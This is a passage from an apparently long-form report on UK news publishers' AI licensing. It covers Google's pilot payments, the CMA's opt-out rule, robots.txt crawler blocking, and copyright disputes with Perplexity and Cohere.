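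Without such a developer, ProRata can pay only for answers that its own technology produces. A publisher gets nothing from ProRata when ChatGPT or Google uses the same article, and nothing for past training. For example, the Danish publishers' organisation signed an agreement with ProRata for a Danish chatbot based on licensed articles, but still went to court against OpenAI.

Payment for use became more popular in 2026, but through companies other than ProRata. Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how their content is used, and the internet company Cloudflare switched in July from charging AI companies per crawl to a system based on answers. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) treats how to measure use as an unresolved question. It cites research suggesting that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its answers.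 The other pages can still be useful, for example by helping a model understand a topic. ProRata's method also misses this kind of use, since it pays for claims that appear in an answer and gives no credit to an article that led the model to leave out a false claim.

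## Google's AI payments to the Guardian and the Financial Times

On 10 December 2025 Google announced an AI pilot programme for news publishers and named the Guardian among its first partners. The Financial Times joined on 11 February 2026, fifteen days before SPUR's launch. Google pays both newspapers, which already had licences with OpenAI and ProRata. But Google was also using publishers' articles in the AI answers on its search page, and publishers couldn't stop this without harming their place in ordinary search results. People in the industry therefore disagree about whether Google is paying for journalism or to avoid conflict with publishers.

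### What Google announced

The pilot tests AI features in Google News, the company's news app and website. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, by Google executives Stein and Zaidi (2025), gives two examples. One is an AI-written overview of an article, which appears on the newspaper's own page within Google News and is meant to give people more context before they click. The other is an audio briefing for people who would rather listen. Google promised that both would credit the publisher and link to its articles. Google's other partners in the pilot included Der Spiegel, El País, The Washington Post and The Times of India.

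An overview on the Guardian's Google News page probably won't lose the paper many readers, because anyone browsing that page has already chosen the Guardian. AI Overviews, the similarly named summaries that Google puts above its search results, are a bigger threat because they can answer a question before the reader has chosen any newspaper. Google didn't mention AI Overviews when it described the pilot.

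Google said it pays for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs" in its commercial partnerships, which it said covered more than 3,000 publications, platforms and other providers. Extended display rights presumably let Google show more of an article than the headline and short extract in a search result. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's computers request data directly from another's, so a publisher could use one to send Google each article as soon as it comes out. Google was describing its partnerships in general and introduced the pilot only in the next paragraph, so the phrase is a rough guide to what the Guardian sold.

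*Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) pointed out that Google, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, didn't talk about licensing. But when Jon Slade announced the Financial Times's deal two months later, he said the newspaper was "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects", according to *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026). Slade didn't say what the projects were, and admitted that he didn't yet know exactly where they would lead.

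Google may have avoided the word because it doesn't accept that it should pay for everything its AI uses. Its representative Roxanne Carter told a UK Parliament committee that it would not pay to train on material freely available on the web, but would make deals for access to archives and "off-platform" material. The Financial Times's paywalled articles fit this policy fairly well. It is harder to see why Google would pay the Guardian, whose website is free to read. Google may want a convenient feed and the right to show longer extracts or, as its critics think, the Guardian's goodwill.

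### The reported terms

The contracts are secret. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026), an August 2026 article that relies largely on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account of them. By then Google was making offers to most large British news publishers, and those offers may differ from the contracts the Guardian and the Financial Times had signed months earlier. Some of the offers covered AI Mode, a version of Google search that answers questions like a chatbot.

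| Reported term | Does it apply to the Guardian and the Financial Times? |
|---|---|
| Single-figure millions a year | Yes, Ponsford names both |
| A two-year contract | Probably, because Ponsford gives this as the length of Google's AI deals in general |
| Confidentiality, and a promise not to sue Google | Possibly, because Ponsford attributes these clauses to the deals in general |
| Take-it-or-leave-it terms | Unclear, because Ponsford is describing how Google presents its offers |
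| The right to leave with 90 days' notice | Unknown, because this comes from one unnamed publisher that was planning to sign |
| Rights to use articles for training, grounding and AI Mode | Unknown, because Ponsford is describing the 2026 offers |

"Single-figure millions" could mean one to nine million, and Ponsford doesn't give a currency. Pounds seem more likely than dollars, since the article gives other payments to British publishers in pounds. In either currency, the range overlaps with OpenAI's reported offers to news organisations in 2024. If the two-year contracts began when the parties announced them, the Guardian's will end in December 2027 and the Financial Times's in February 2028.

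The fee may not all be new money. If the Guardian gave up a payment from News Showcase, Google's older payment programme, to join the pilot, it gained only the difference between the two. National newspapers in Britain were getting £1m or more a year from Showcase. Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that Google was offering the AI deals to all its Showcase partners in the UK. He thought a publisher that refused could lose Showcase income it had already budgeted for, and might have to cut newsroom jobs. When Press Gazette asked whether AI deals were replacing Showcase deals, Google said it was still renewing Showcase agreements, which doesn't rule out replacing some of them.

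Google may have toughened its terms after the first publishers signed. The Information, a technology news site, described Google as "tightening the screws" in talks with publishers about the pilot. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) reports that by June Google was asking publishers that joined for broad rights over their content, and that they stood to lose fees if they didn't allow training. The Guardian and the Financial Times may have got narrower contracts by signing early. Slade called the negotiations "a long road" and thanked Google for recognising what mattered to the newspaper in a licence, which suggests the terms were negotiable. But Slade was announcing a deal and had reason to present the terms favourably.

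If the Financial Times can also cut off its live feed to Google, doing so would be a weaker sanction than cutting off OpenAI's. Google already copies newspapers for search and can use those copies in AI Overviews without a special feed.

### Why publishers couldn't refuse Google

A publisher can ask OpenAI not to crawl its site and lose little except visits from ChatGPT. Google, however, also used the pages it collected for its search engine to write AI answers. If the Guardian had blocked Google's search crawler, a person searching for news of the supermarket closures would have found its competitors' articles instead. Google handles more than 90% of online searches in the UK, according to Press Gazette, so hardly any publisher could do without its search traffic.

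Google offered publishers a setting, Google-Extended, to withhold their articles from AI products outside search, such as its Gemini chatbot, but the setting didn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. According to PPC Land (2026), publishers had to choose for roughly eighteen months between accepting Google's AI search features and losing visibility in ordinary search.

This also weakened publishers in payment negotiations with Google. OpenAI had reason to pay the Financial Times for text that was hard to get elsewhere, but Google could use much of publishers' work without a contract, and a publisher that withdrew would suffer more than Google. An effective way to opt out would therefore give publishers something to sell. Google told the parliamentary committee that it makes deals for opted-out content.

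### The regulator's rule

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can set rules for a company it designates as having "strategic market status", which means substantial, entrenched market power in a digital activity. The designation does not mean the company has broken the law. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. On 28 January 2026 it proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI without a penalty in search. The consultation closed on 25 February, the day before SPUR's launch.

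On the day of the proposal, Google said it was already looking at an opt-out. On 11 February, at the conference where Slade announced the Financial Times's deal, Google's Sulina Connal called the opt-out a "huge engineering project". By 18 March, Google had said it was developing one. VideoWeek (2026) reported that publishers worried about how it would work, and that the Daily Mail's owner, DMG Media, wanted Google to get permission first instead of making publishers opt out.

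The BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times all asked the CMA for a tougher rule, with separate controls for training, grounding and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular job). The BBC and the Guardian also favoured making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block one and allow the other. The Guardian was already in Google's pilot at the time and the Financial Times was joining it, so Google's payments didn't stop either newspaper from lobbying against it, though their contracts may stop them from suing.

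The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), its final decision of 3 June, gave publishers some of what they wanted. Google must:

- let publishers withhold their articles from training, fine-tuning and grounding, both in search and in its other AI products
- let them do this for single pages or sections of a site when it grounds AI answers in search
- not lower their ranking in ordinary search results for opting out
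- show them how often its AI search features display their articles and how often people click
- take reasonable steps to credit articles clearly and accurately in AI search answers, and give users a clear way to reach them

The CMA added fine-tuning after the consultation, partly because it thought publishers would have a stronger bargaining position if they could withhold their articles from it. It rejected separate crawlers, which it considered about as effective as the controls but less proportionate. It also decided against separate controls for each AI search feature because it feared they would become too complicated. The rule therefore does not give publishers the right to appear in AI Overviews but not in AI Mode, although a publisher might reasonably want to charge different prices for the two.

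The rule has other gaps. Google doesn't have to remove articles from models already trained on them. It can also still get withheld articles from open-source datasets, which the Financial Times and the Guardian had both objected to. And the rule covers only AI answers shown to users in the UK, so it gives the Guardian no control over those shown to its many American readers.

### What opt-out exists now

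On the day of the CMA's decision, Google introduced a switch that lets website owners exclude their sites from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's personalised feed of articles. The switch is in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. Google planned to test it with a small group of British site owners before offering it worldwide, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* later described it as rolling out to selected website owners.

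Most of the CMA's rule took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer the control for single pages, which would let a newspaper keep its exclusives out of AI answers but leave its recipes in.

Publishers had trouble deciding whether to use the switch because they didn't know how many readers they would lose. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer, complained in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that Google included everyone by default but withheld the click data publishers needed. Dobler (2026) explains in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* that since 3 December Google has had to report clicks from UK users. But the CMA lets Google combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

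Better data may not be enough if Cohen and Davies (2026) are right in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*. They told the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed compulsory licensing instead. They argued that a European directive had already given publishers the right to refuse or demand a fee, but Google's greater bargaining power undermined it. AI Overviews are also so prominent that a publisher might not dare to leave them while its competitors stay. The CMA still expects its rule to improve publishers' bargaining position, but it has promised to bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if necessary, which could include rules on payment.

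The pilot adds another cost to opting out. Tobitt (2026) noted in July, in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If this applies to the Guardian and the Financial Times, opting out could cost each of them millions a year. The CMA's rule protects a publisher's place in search results, but losing a contract is a different kind of penalty.

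Ponsford warned that the deals could make the CMA's decision largely irrelevant if most British publishers signed away their new rights. But the CMA intends to monitor deals between Google and publishers because more of them could mean that Google has a stronger incentive to pay. A publisher might sign because the opt-out had strengthened its position or because it was too weak to use the opt-out, so the number of deals can't show whether the rule is working. Higher prices after June, or contracts that left publishers free to opt out, would be better evidence.

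### Are the payments News Showcase again?

Google launched News Showcase in October 2020, promising publishers around the world $1bn over three years. By then it had spent most of a decade fighting publishers over whether it should pay to display extracts in Google News, according to *Why Google’s $1 billion deal with news publishers isn’t the end* (Meyer, 2020). Ponsford says many people see Showcase as a way to buy goodwill and avoid regulation, because British publishers got large sums for appearing in an "obscure corner" of Google News. Google paid most generously in Australia, where it faced the toughest legislators, which suggests that the price depended at least partly on political pressure. In *‘Renting your enemy’*, an investigation of more than 2,000 of Google's contracts with news outlets, Penrose also describes the contracts as a way to avoid regulatory pressure.

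David Buttle, a consultant who had run platform strategy at the Financial Times and later became SPUR's project lead, argued that Google was doing the same thing with AI in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* (Buttle, 2025), five days after Google announced the pilot. He expected regulators to eventually force Google to let publishers choose how it uses their work. Google would then need their consent. It could get this by creating a real market, in which publishers set prices and Google paid whenever it summarised their articles in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini, or by paying for minor products under contracts that secured access for the products that mattered.

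Buttle believed that Google had chosen the second way. The pilot's features were in Google News, not in the AI search products that he said cut clicks from search by 35% to 50%. Google also said it was paying for display rights and delivery, not for the use of articles in AI. Buttle expected Google to sign the largest publishers first, set a market norm, and leave many smaller publishers with nothing. Publishers would then get an arbitrary flat fee while Google kept the gains as more people used its AI products.

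The contracts were secret, so he was inferring all this from a short announcement. Later reports support much of it. The offers to British publishers reportedly included training, grounding and AI Mode, which go well beyond overviews in Google News. A source with close knowledge of Google told Ponsford that the contracts were "no-sue deals" with no product value, and predicted they would disappear. Buttle's prediction about smaller publishers is harder to judge. By August 2026 more than 200 publications had joined the pilot, a small share of the 2,800 in Showcase.

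Google, however, told Press Gazette that the programme pays for "enhanced content rights" and specialised delivery, and explores how AI can help people "cut through information overload" and decide what to click on. Connal described Google's relationship with publishers as a "two-way exchange" and said their concerns about credit had led it to add more links to AI Overviews. In June 2026 Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*).

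Slade commended Google for "being prepared to listen and act". He saw the deal as a chance to move away from a system that rewards clickbait and copies, and towards one that pays the organisations that do original reporting. In parts of the speech that FT Strategies published, he also said that partnerships must respect editorial independence and include accountability for accuracy. Unlike Buttle, Slade knew what was in the Financial Times's contract, which is a reason to take his view seriously. But he was speaking beside a new business partner at his own company's conference, and he didn't say that Google had agreed to pay for each use.

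The two views are partly compatible. A fixed payment for a vague set of rights can be good business for the Financial Times, which earns most of its money from subscribers, and still set a bad precedent for publishers that depend on visits from search. Ponsford makes a similar distinction when he notes that the Guardian and the Financial Times both rely largely on money from readers, and he describes publishers' choice as a prisoner's dilemma.

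Google has since moved closer to paying for AI use. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in September, in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, that Google had been quietly expanding a separate scheme, though some critics were sceptical. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* described tests in which Google paid publishers according to how much their content contributed to AI answers in search and other products. In October Google also acknowledged paying news publications for the "use of their content to develop new AI features", according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). Paying by contribution is much closer than a flat fee to what Buttle had asked for, although he also wanted publishers to set their own prices.

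## The BBC and the Telegraph: no licence, and blocked crawlers

Tobitt wrote on the day of SPUR's launch that the BBC and the Telegraph were the only founders that had not signed an AI licensing deal. The BBC had discussed one and publicly objected to AI companies copying its website for training. The Telegraph had no settled owner for most of this period, and its executives made few public statements about AI licensing.

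### The BBC's talks about its archive

In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that the BBC was in talks to sell technology companies access to its archives for training AI models. *BBC in talks to sell archive to tech companies* (Robson, 2024) cites the newspaper's sources in naming Amazon as one of the companies that had met the BBC. Neither side has announced a deal.

In its response, reported in Arab News' *Britain’s BBC considers building in-house AI model*, the BBC didn't deny the talks but said it had "no agreement with any organization" to use its archive to train language models for commercial tools. This didn't rule out a research project, or a licence covering only grounding or display. Tobitt's statement two years later is broader and makes either kind of deal unlikely.

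The BBC was also considering building its own AI model to help its journalists find and write stories. Robson describes a model trained on television and radio programmes, but a BBC spokesperson confirmed only a language model trained on text, whose output would stay inside the BBC. That month, an executive had told a parliamentary committee that the BBC might train a model alone or with a partner. A partner would probably have needed access to the archive, so the plan for a model and the talks about a sale may have overlapped.

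In June 2025, Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, was still calling for "muscular partnerships with the big American tech companies", including joint ventures that would create value for the British public. He told a London conference that the BBC needed such partnerships, but also that "we need to protect our national IP", according to The Hollywood Reporter's *BBC Boss* (2025). It isn't clear that he had AI licences in mind, since the partnerships could also have covered distribution or technology. Seventeen days later, the Financial Times reported that the BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action.

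### Why a BBC licence is harder to agree

Households have already paid for the BBC's archive through the licence fee, so the BBC has to show that selling access to it would benefit them. A sale is still possible, since the BBC's commercial arm, BBC Studios, sells programmes around the world. But an AI developer that buys BBC journalism might compete with BBC News for British audiences, while a foreign broadcaster that buys a BBC drama doesn't.

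Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's director of nations, said in a 2023 blog post that scraping BBC data without permission to train AI models was not "in the public interest", and that the BBC was taking steps to protect licence fee payers. He wanted to agree "a more structured and sustainable approach" with technology companies, so he was not objecting to training itself.

The duty to licence fee payers could also be a reason to sign. Money from an AI company would help pay for journalism, and a publicly funded broadcaster has good reason to want its reporting in the products people use for news. However, unlike the Guardian and the Financial Times, the BBC has to justify its contracts to Parliament, and it might struggle to defend a secret price or a deal that favoured one American company's users.

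Rights held by other people also make licensing difficult for the BBC. Under British law an employer normally owns the copyright in its employees' work, but freelancers keep theirs unless a contract transfers it. A BBC programme may also contain music, agency pictures and performances that the BBC has permission to broadcast but not to license for AI training. The BBC would have to check old contracts and perhaps negotiate new ones. Articles by its own journalists would be much simpler to license, although it would still need to check photographs and agency reports.

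The BBC included a general commitment to artists' rights in the principles for using AI that it announced in 2023, according to ChannelNews' *BBC Blocks Data Scrubbing But Open To AI-Powered Journalism*. But there is no public evidence that contributors' rights, or any other single obstacle, stopped a deal with Amazon or anyone else.

### What is known about the Telegraph

The best evidence that the Telegraph had no licence is a single remark in Tobitt's article about the launch. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) also lists no deal for the Telegraph, but it could miss secret contracts. Ponsford wrote in August 2026 that many British publishers were privately signing with Google. The Telegraph had taken part in Google's News Showcase and may have had an offer by then.

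One source does link the Telegraph to an earlier AI licence. A one-line summary of Thomas's November 2024 Financial Times report, probably its subheading, includes the Telegraph among the groups that had agreed licences with ProRata.

The summary is probably wrong. The article's opening names the Daily Mail's owner, the Guardian and Sky News, but not the Telegraph (Thomas, 2024). Neither ProRata nor Maher mentioned the Telegraph in their accounts of the deals. ProRata didn't name it among its partners in June 2025 either, though the company said there were "hundreds more".

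Tobitt's remark is stronger evidence. Tobitt excluded only the BBC and the Telegraph from the founders with AI deals. Sky News's only known deal was with ProRata, so Tobitt was presumably counting ProRata agreements and would have counted one for the Telegraph if it had existed.

The Telegraph's executives have talked more about using AI than about selling articles to AI companies. The main exception is the open letter that Anna Jones, then its chief executive, signed for SPUR's launch. Her successor, Carolin Hulshoff Pol, told staff in October 2026 that she wanted to build a "global, AI-powered premium media and intelligence business" (Brooker, 2026, *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*). Staff also heard that the company would seek revenue from licensing, video, puzzles, events and other products. The licensing could include AI deals, but newspapers also license articles for reprinting.

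### Three years of uncertain ownership

Lloyds Bank took control of the Telegraph in June 2023 to recover the Barclay family's debts. RedBird IMI acquired the paper later that year by agreeing to pay off £1.2bn of those debts. The Telegraph's journalists rebelled against an owner with money from Abu Dhabi, and the government changed the law on foreign states owning newspapers. RedBird IMI then had to find a buyer.

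When SPUR launched, the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, had agreed to buy the Telegraph for £400m at once and another £100m within two years, but investigations requested by the government were delaying the sale. Eight days later, the German group Axel Springer outbid DMGT with an offer of £575m, or $766m (Associated Press, 2026, *Axel Springer strikes $766 million deal to buy the Telegraph*). Axel Springer had few businesses in Britain and didn't face the same competition investigation. It completed the purchase on 30 June 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Axel Springer promises ‘AI-powered transformation’ as it completes Telegraph deal*).

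Hulshoff Pol told staff that during the sale the Telegraph had "limited ability to invest, adapt and move" as fast as the market required. This makes it more plausible that the sale delayed an AI licence, but she didn't mention licences, and she was justifying up to 100 job cuts. The Telegraph also made progress in other areas, and Jones said digital subscriptions had risen by a third over the three years.

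The Telegraph could have used the money from a licence. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer gave Telegraph £7m loan months before takeover*, it made a pre-tax loss of £3.9m in 2025 and borrowed £7m from Axel Springer months before the takeover. A fee at the top of OpenAI's reported range, about £4m a year, would have roughly covered the loss.

The Telegraph's accounts also show why it might not have been in a hurry to sign an AI licence. Digital subscription revenue grew by 8% to £87.4m, so AI answers evidently hadn't stopped people from paying for its journalism. Revenue from its travel and lifestyle sections fell by 20%, which the company blamed on Google's AI Overviews taking readers away. A licence with OpenAI would have brought in some money but done nothing about Google's summaries.

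### Does Axel Springer's OpenAI licence cover the Telegraph?

According to Reuters' *Global news publisher Axel Springer partners with OpenAI in landmark deal* (2023), Axel Springer's December 2023 licence with OpenAI lets ChatGPT summarise articles from brands "including Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt", even when the articles normally require a subscription. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI would also pay to train its models on Axel Springer's content.

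Neither Axel Springer nor OpenAI has announced that their licence now includes the Telegraph. The contract might cover every title the group owns, or only a fixed list. The Financial Times's licence doesn't extend to the rest of Nikkei, so OpenAI's licences don't always cover a whole group. It is also unclear whether Axel Springer's AI agreements with Microsoft and ProRata include the Telegraph.

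The OpenAI licence reportedly runs for three years, so it would end around mid-December 2026. Axel Springer would have owned the Telegraph for less than six months by then, and may have seen little point in amending a contract that was about to end when it could conveniently add the paper at renewal. Until then, the Telegraph's articles could be in ChatGPT under Axel Springer's contract, even though the paper has no known licence of its own.

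### How robots.txt works

A publisher that doesn't want to license its work can try to keep AI crawlers out, usually starting with robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. The invented example below would suit a newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers but doesn't want AI developers to train on its articles.

```
User-agent: GPTBot
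Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the line below it gives the rule. A slash alone means the whole site. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of the web many AI developers have used for training. OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name, and the newspaper asks these crawlers only to avoid readers' account pages. A new AI crawler could therefore copy all the articles without breaking the file's rules until the newspaper added the crawler's name.

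Robots.txt is also a poor substitute for a contract because it has no standard way to state a price, or to allow a short quotation but forbid a long summary. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

AI companies run different crawlers for different jobs, and don't promise that all of them will obey robots.txt. The table draws on *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) and on PPC Land (2026), which compared the companies' documentation.

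| Crawler | Company | Job | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collects training text | Follows it |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers | Follows it |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Opens a page to answer a user's question | The rules may not apply |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Collects training text | Follows it |
| Claude-User | Anthropic | Opens a page to answer a user's question | Follows it |
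| Perplexity-User | Perplexity | Opens a page to answer a user's question | The rules may not apply |

OpenAI and Perplexity argue that opening a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web on their own initiative. The distinction matters little to a newspaper if the user reads the answer and never visits its site.

### Which crawlers the five publishers block

By early October 2023 the BBC had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, according to DailyAI's *BBC blocks ChatGPT bot, explores Gen AI to create content* (2023). Blocking both made sense because OpenAI could otherwise have got BBC articles from Common Crawl's archive. ChatGPT had also just gained access to the live web, so it might use that day's BBC news in its answers.

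The Guardian had announced a block on OpenAI's crawler a month earlier. Much less is publicly known about which AI crawlers the Financial Times, Sky News and the Telegraph block. Slade said in June 2025 that publishers were all spending more each year to hold their content back. Since robots.txt costs almost nothing, this suggests that the Financial Times, at least, uses other measures too.

The BBC's choices were fairly common. About a third of the world's 1,000 most popular websites blocked OpenAI and a fifth blocked Common Crawl, but only a tenth blocked Google, according to a tracker cited in a Reuters Institute study of news sites' robots.txt files during 2023.

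Publishers with licences also have reason to block crawlers. OpenAI would have less reason to keep paying the Financial Times if other AI companies could collect the same articles for free. But a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, cited by PPC Land, found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. The study measured visits by people, so the drop wasn't just fewer bot visits.

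### How often AI crawlers ignore the rules

The best-known measurements come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and helps websites charge them. Its *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages disallowed by robots.txt. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday.

PPC Land gives a figure of about 15% for European websites in the first half of 2026. This figure covers only one region and only bots that open pages in response to users' questions, so it doesn't show that behaviour improved. ChatGPT-User was one of three bots that reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

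TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. It also counts every request to a forbidden page as a violation, even when the bot's operator never promised to follow the file. But its figures could also be too low, because some bots disguise themselves as human visitors. In August 2025, for example, Cloudflare found Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had blocked its official one.

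Publishers' servers can refuse requests from known crawlers, and companies such as Cloudflare offer this as a service. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in a year. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and bots acting for users on pages with advertising, but only for websites new to its service. Blocking is much stronger than robots.txt, which only asks crawlers to stay away, but the system still has to recognise the bot.

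### Text that AI companies already have

Even a perfect block affects only future visits. It doesn't delete the copies already in a developer's training data or Common Crawl's archive, or change a model that has learned from them. The BBC's news website had been open to crawlers for about 25 years when the BBC blocked OpenAI, and Robson reports that some BBC executives feared AI companies had already taken its content. The Danish publishers suing OpenAI similarly complain that they had no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

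A block also doesn't cover copies on other websites. If another site reposts a BBC article, an AI company can collect it there.

This weakens the BBC's position if it tries to sell its archive for training. An AI developer that already has the text has less reason to pay for old web articles, though it may pay for legal certainty or for programmes and documents that were never online. New articles are easier to protect because nobody has copied them yet. But operators of the bots that fetch new articles for AI answers often don't promise to follow robots.txt, so the BBC and the Telegraph need their servers to block those bots.

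## Claims over copying: the BBC against Perplexity, the Guardian against Cohere

In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity for copying its journalism, the first time it had taken such action against an AI company. The Guardian had already joined thirteen other publishers in suing Cohere in New York on 13 February 2025, the day before it announced its licence with OpenAI. The BBC's threat has had no publicly known result. The Cohere case has survived an early challenge but hasn't reached trial.

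### The BBC's letter to Perplexity

In a letter to Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, the BBC said the company's chatbot was reproducing BBC content "verbatim", according to the BBC's own news report. The BBC called this copyright infringement in the UK and a breach of its terms of use. It also said Perplexity was "clearly not respecting robots.txt", the file in which the BBC had disallowed two of the company's crawlers. The Decoder's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action over alleged unauthorized use* reports that the BBC also accused Perplexity of training its standard model, Sonar, on BBC material. The BBC cited its own research into errors in chatbots' news summaries as evidence of harm to its reputation.

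The BBC demanded that Perplexity stop using its content, delete any it held and propose compensation for what it had already used. Otherwise the BBC might seek an injunction ordering it to stop, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup Perplexity over content scraping*. The request for compensation left room for a deal, and Perplexity was already sharing revenue with some other publishers.

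Perplexity replied that the BBC would "do anything to preserve Google's illegal monopoly". It didn't explain how Google was relevant. It may have meant that Google benefits when publishers restrict its competitors, but that doesn't address whether Perplexity copied BBC articles.

Perplexity's more general statements address some of the allegations. The company says it doesn't build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular products, and so doesn't use websites' content for pre-training. But this doesn't cover fine-tuning another developer's model, which could be what the BBC alleges about Sonar.

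Srinivas had also denied, in a 2024 interview, that Perplexity's crawlers ignored robots.txt. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as crawling, because Perplexity doesn't promise that the bot it uses to open pages for users will follow robots.txt. That disagreement wouldn't explain the undeclared crawlers that Cloudflare reported two months after the BBC's letter became public.

Neither the BBC nor Perplexity has announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a licence since. Perplexity may have changed its practices or paid the BBC privately, or the BBC may have decided that suing wasn't worth the cost. A private licence seems less likely, because the BBC still had no reported AI deal in February 2026.

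### How strong the BBC's claim is in Britain

The BBC probably has a stronger claim over Perplexity's answers than over training. If someone in Britain asks about a BBC story and gets several paragraphs of it word for word, the BBC can save the answer and compare it with the article. Even if Perplexity made its copy on a server abroad, it sent the text to a reader in Britain, and British law restricts communicating a work to the public as well as copying it. The BBC would find it much harder to challenge a summary in new words.

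The BBC can also argue that Perplexity breached its terms of use, regardless of how much of the BBC's wording appears in an answer. But it would have to show that Perplexity had agreed to those terms, and a crawler doesn't click to accept them.

Training is harder to challenge because copyright law applies country by country, which is why Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI. It also dropped its claim about the outputs of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025 therefore didn't decide either of the questions that matter most to the BBC.

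Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which in British law covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy", such as a pirated DVD, when they know or have reason to believe that it is one. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights, or parameters, in Britain would have infringed its copyright, so importing the finished model was unlawful.

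The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted part of this argument. The law covers intangible articles as well as physical ones, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, so a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But Stable Diffusion didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures, so it wasn't an infringing copy of them.

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. If Getty wins, developers that train abroad could be liable when they bring their models into Britain. The BBC might still not benefit, because Perplexity's users get answers over the internet and may never receive the model, whereas people can download Stable Diffusion.

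If Getty loses, a publisher could still win by showing that a model does store its work, as Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* points out. This may be easier with text than with Getty's pictures, since language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. But Perplexity holds most of the evidence about how it trained Sonar.

### What the publishers accuse Cohere of

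The Guardian and the other publishers avoided this difficulty by suing in the United States. Cohere is Canadian, but it trains and hosts all its models in the US, according to Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), named after the first plaintiff listed. The other plaintiffs include Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Politico and the Los Angeles Times. The publishers list more than 4,000 articles that they say Cohere copied for Command, the family of models it sells mainly to businesses.

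The publishers say Cohere copied articles for training by scraping websites itself and by using C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. The Guardian's website was the sixth-largest source in one version of C4. The publishers also think some of Command's answers came from old training copies. In 2024, for example, Command responded to a request for a 2019 Newsday article with text that Cohere had apparently copied in December 2021.

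They make a separate claim about grounding, in which Command searches the web before it answers. A panel called "Under the Hood" lets users read the pages it relied on, generally in full. In October 2024 Business Insider published an article about Disney at 11:08 a.m., and Cohere apparently copied it at 12:55 p.m. By 1:14 p.m. Command was giving almost the whole article to a user who had asked for it, including a notice that the story was only for subscribers.

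Five of the publishers had used robots.txt to tell Cohere not to crawl their sites. The Guardian was not one of them, but the publishers argue that Cohere needed permission either way.

The claim about summaries is more difficult because anyone may repeat facts. The publishers say Command takes more than facts. In one example, a user asked what the Toronto Star had reported about Ticketmaster and stolen Taylor Swift tickets. Command's answer opened with wording similar to the article's, introduced the same fan, then followed the article's order through other fans' experiences and Ticketmaster's response. Much of the wording was new, but the publishers argue that someone who reads such a summary does not need the article.

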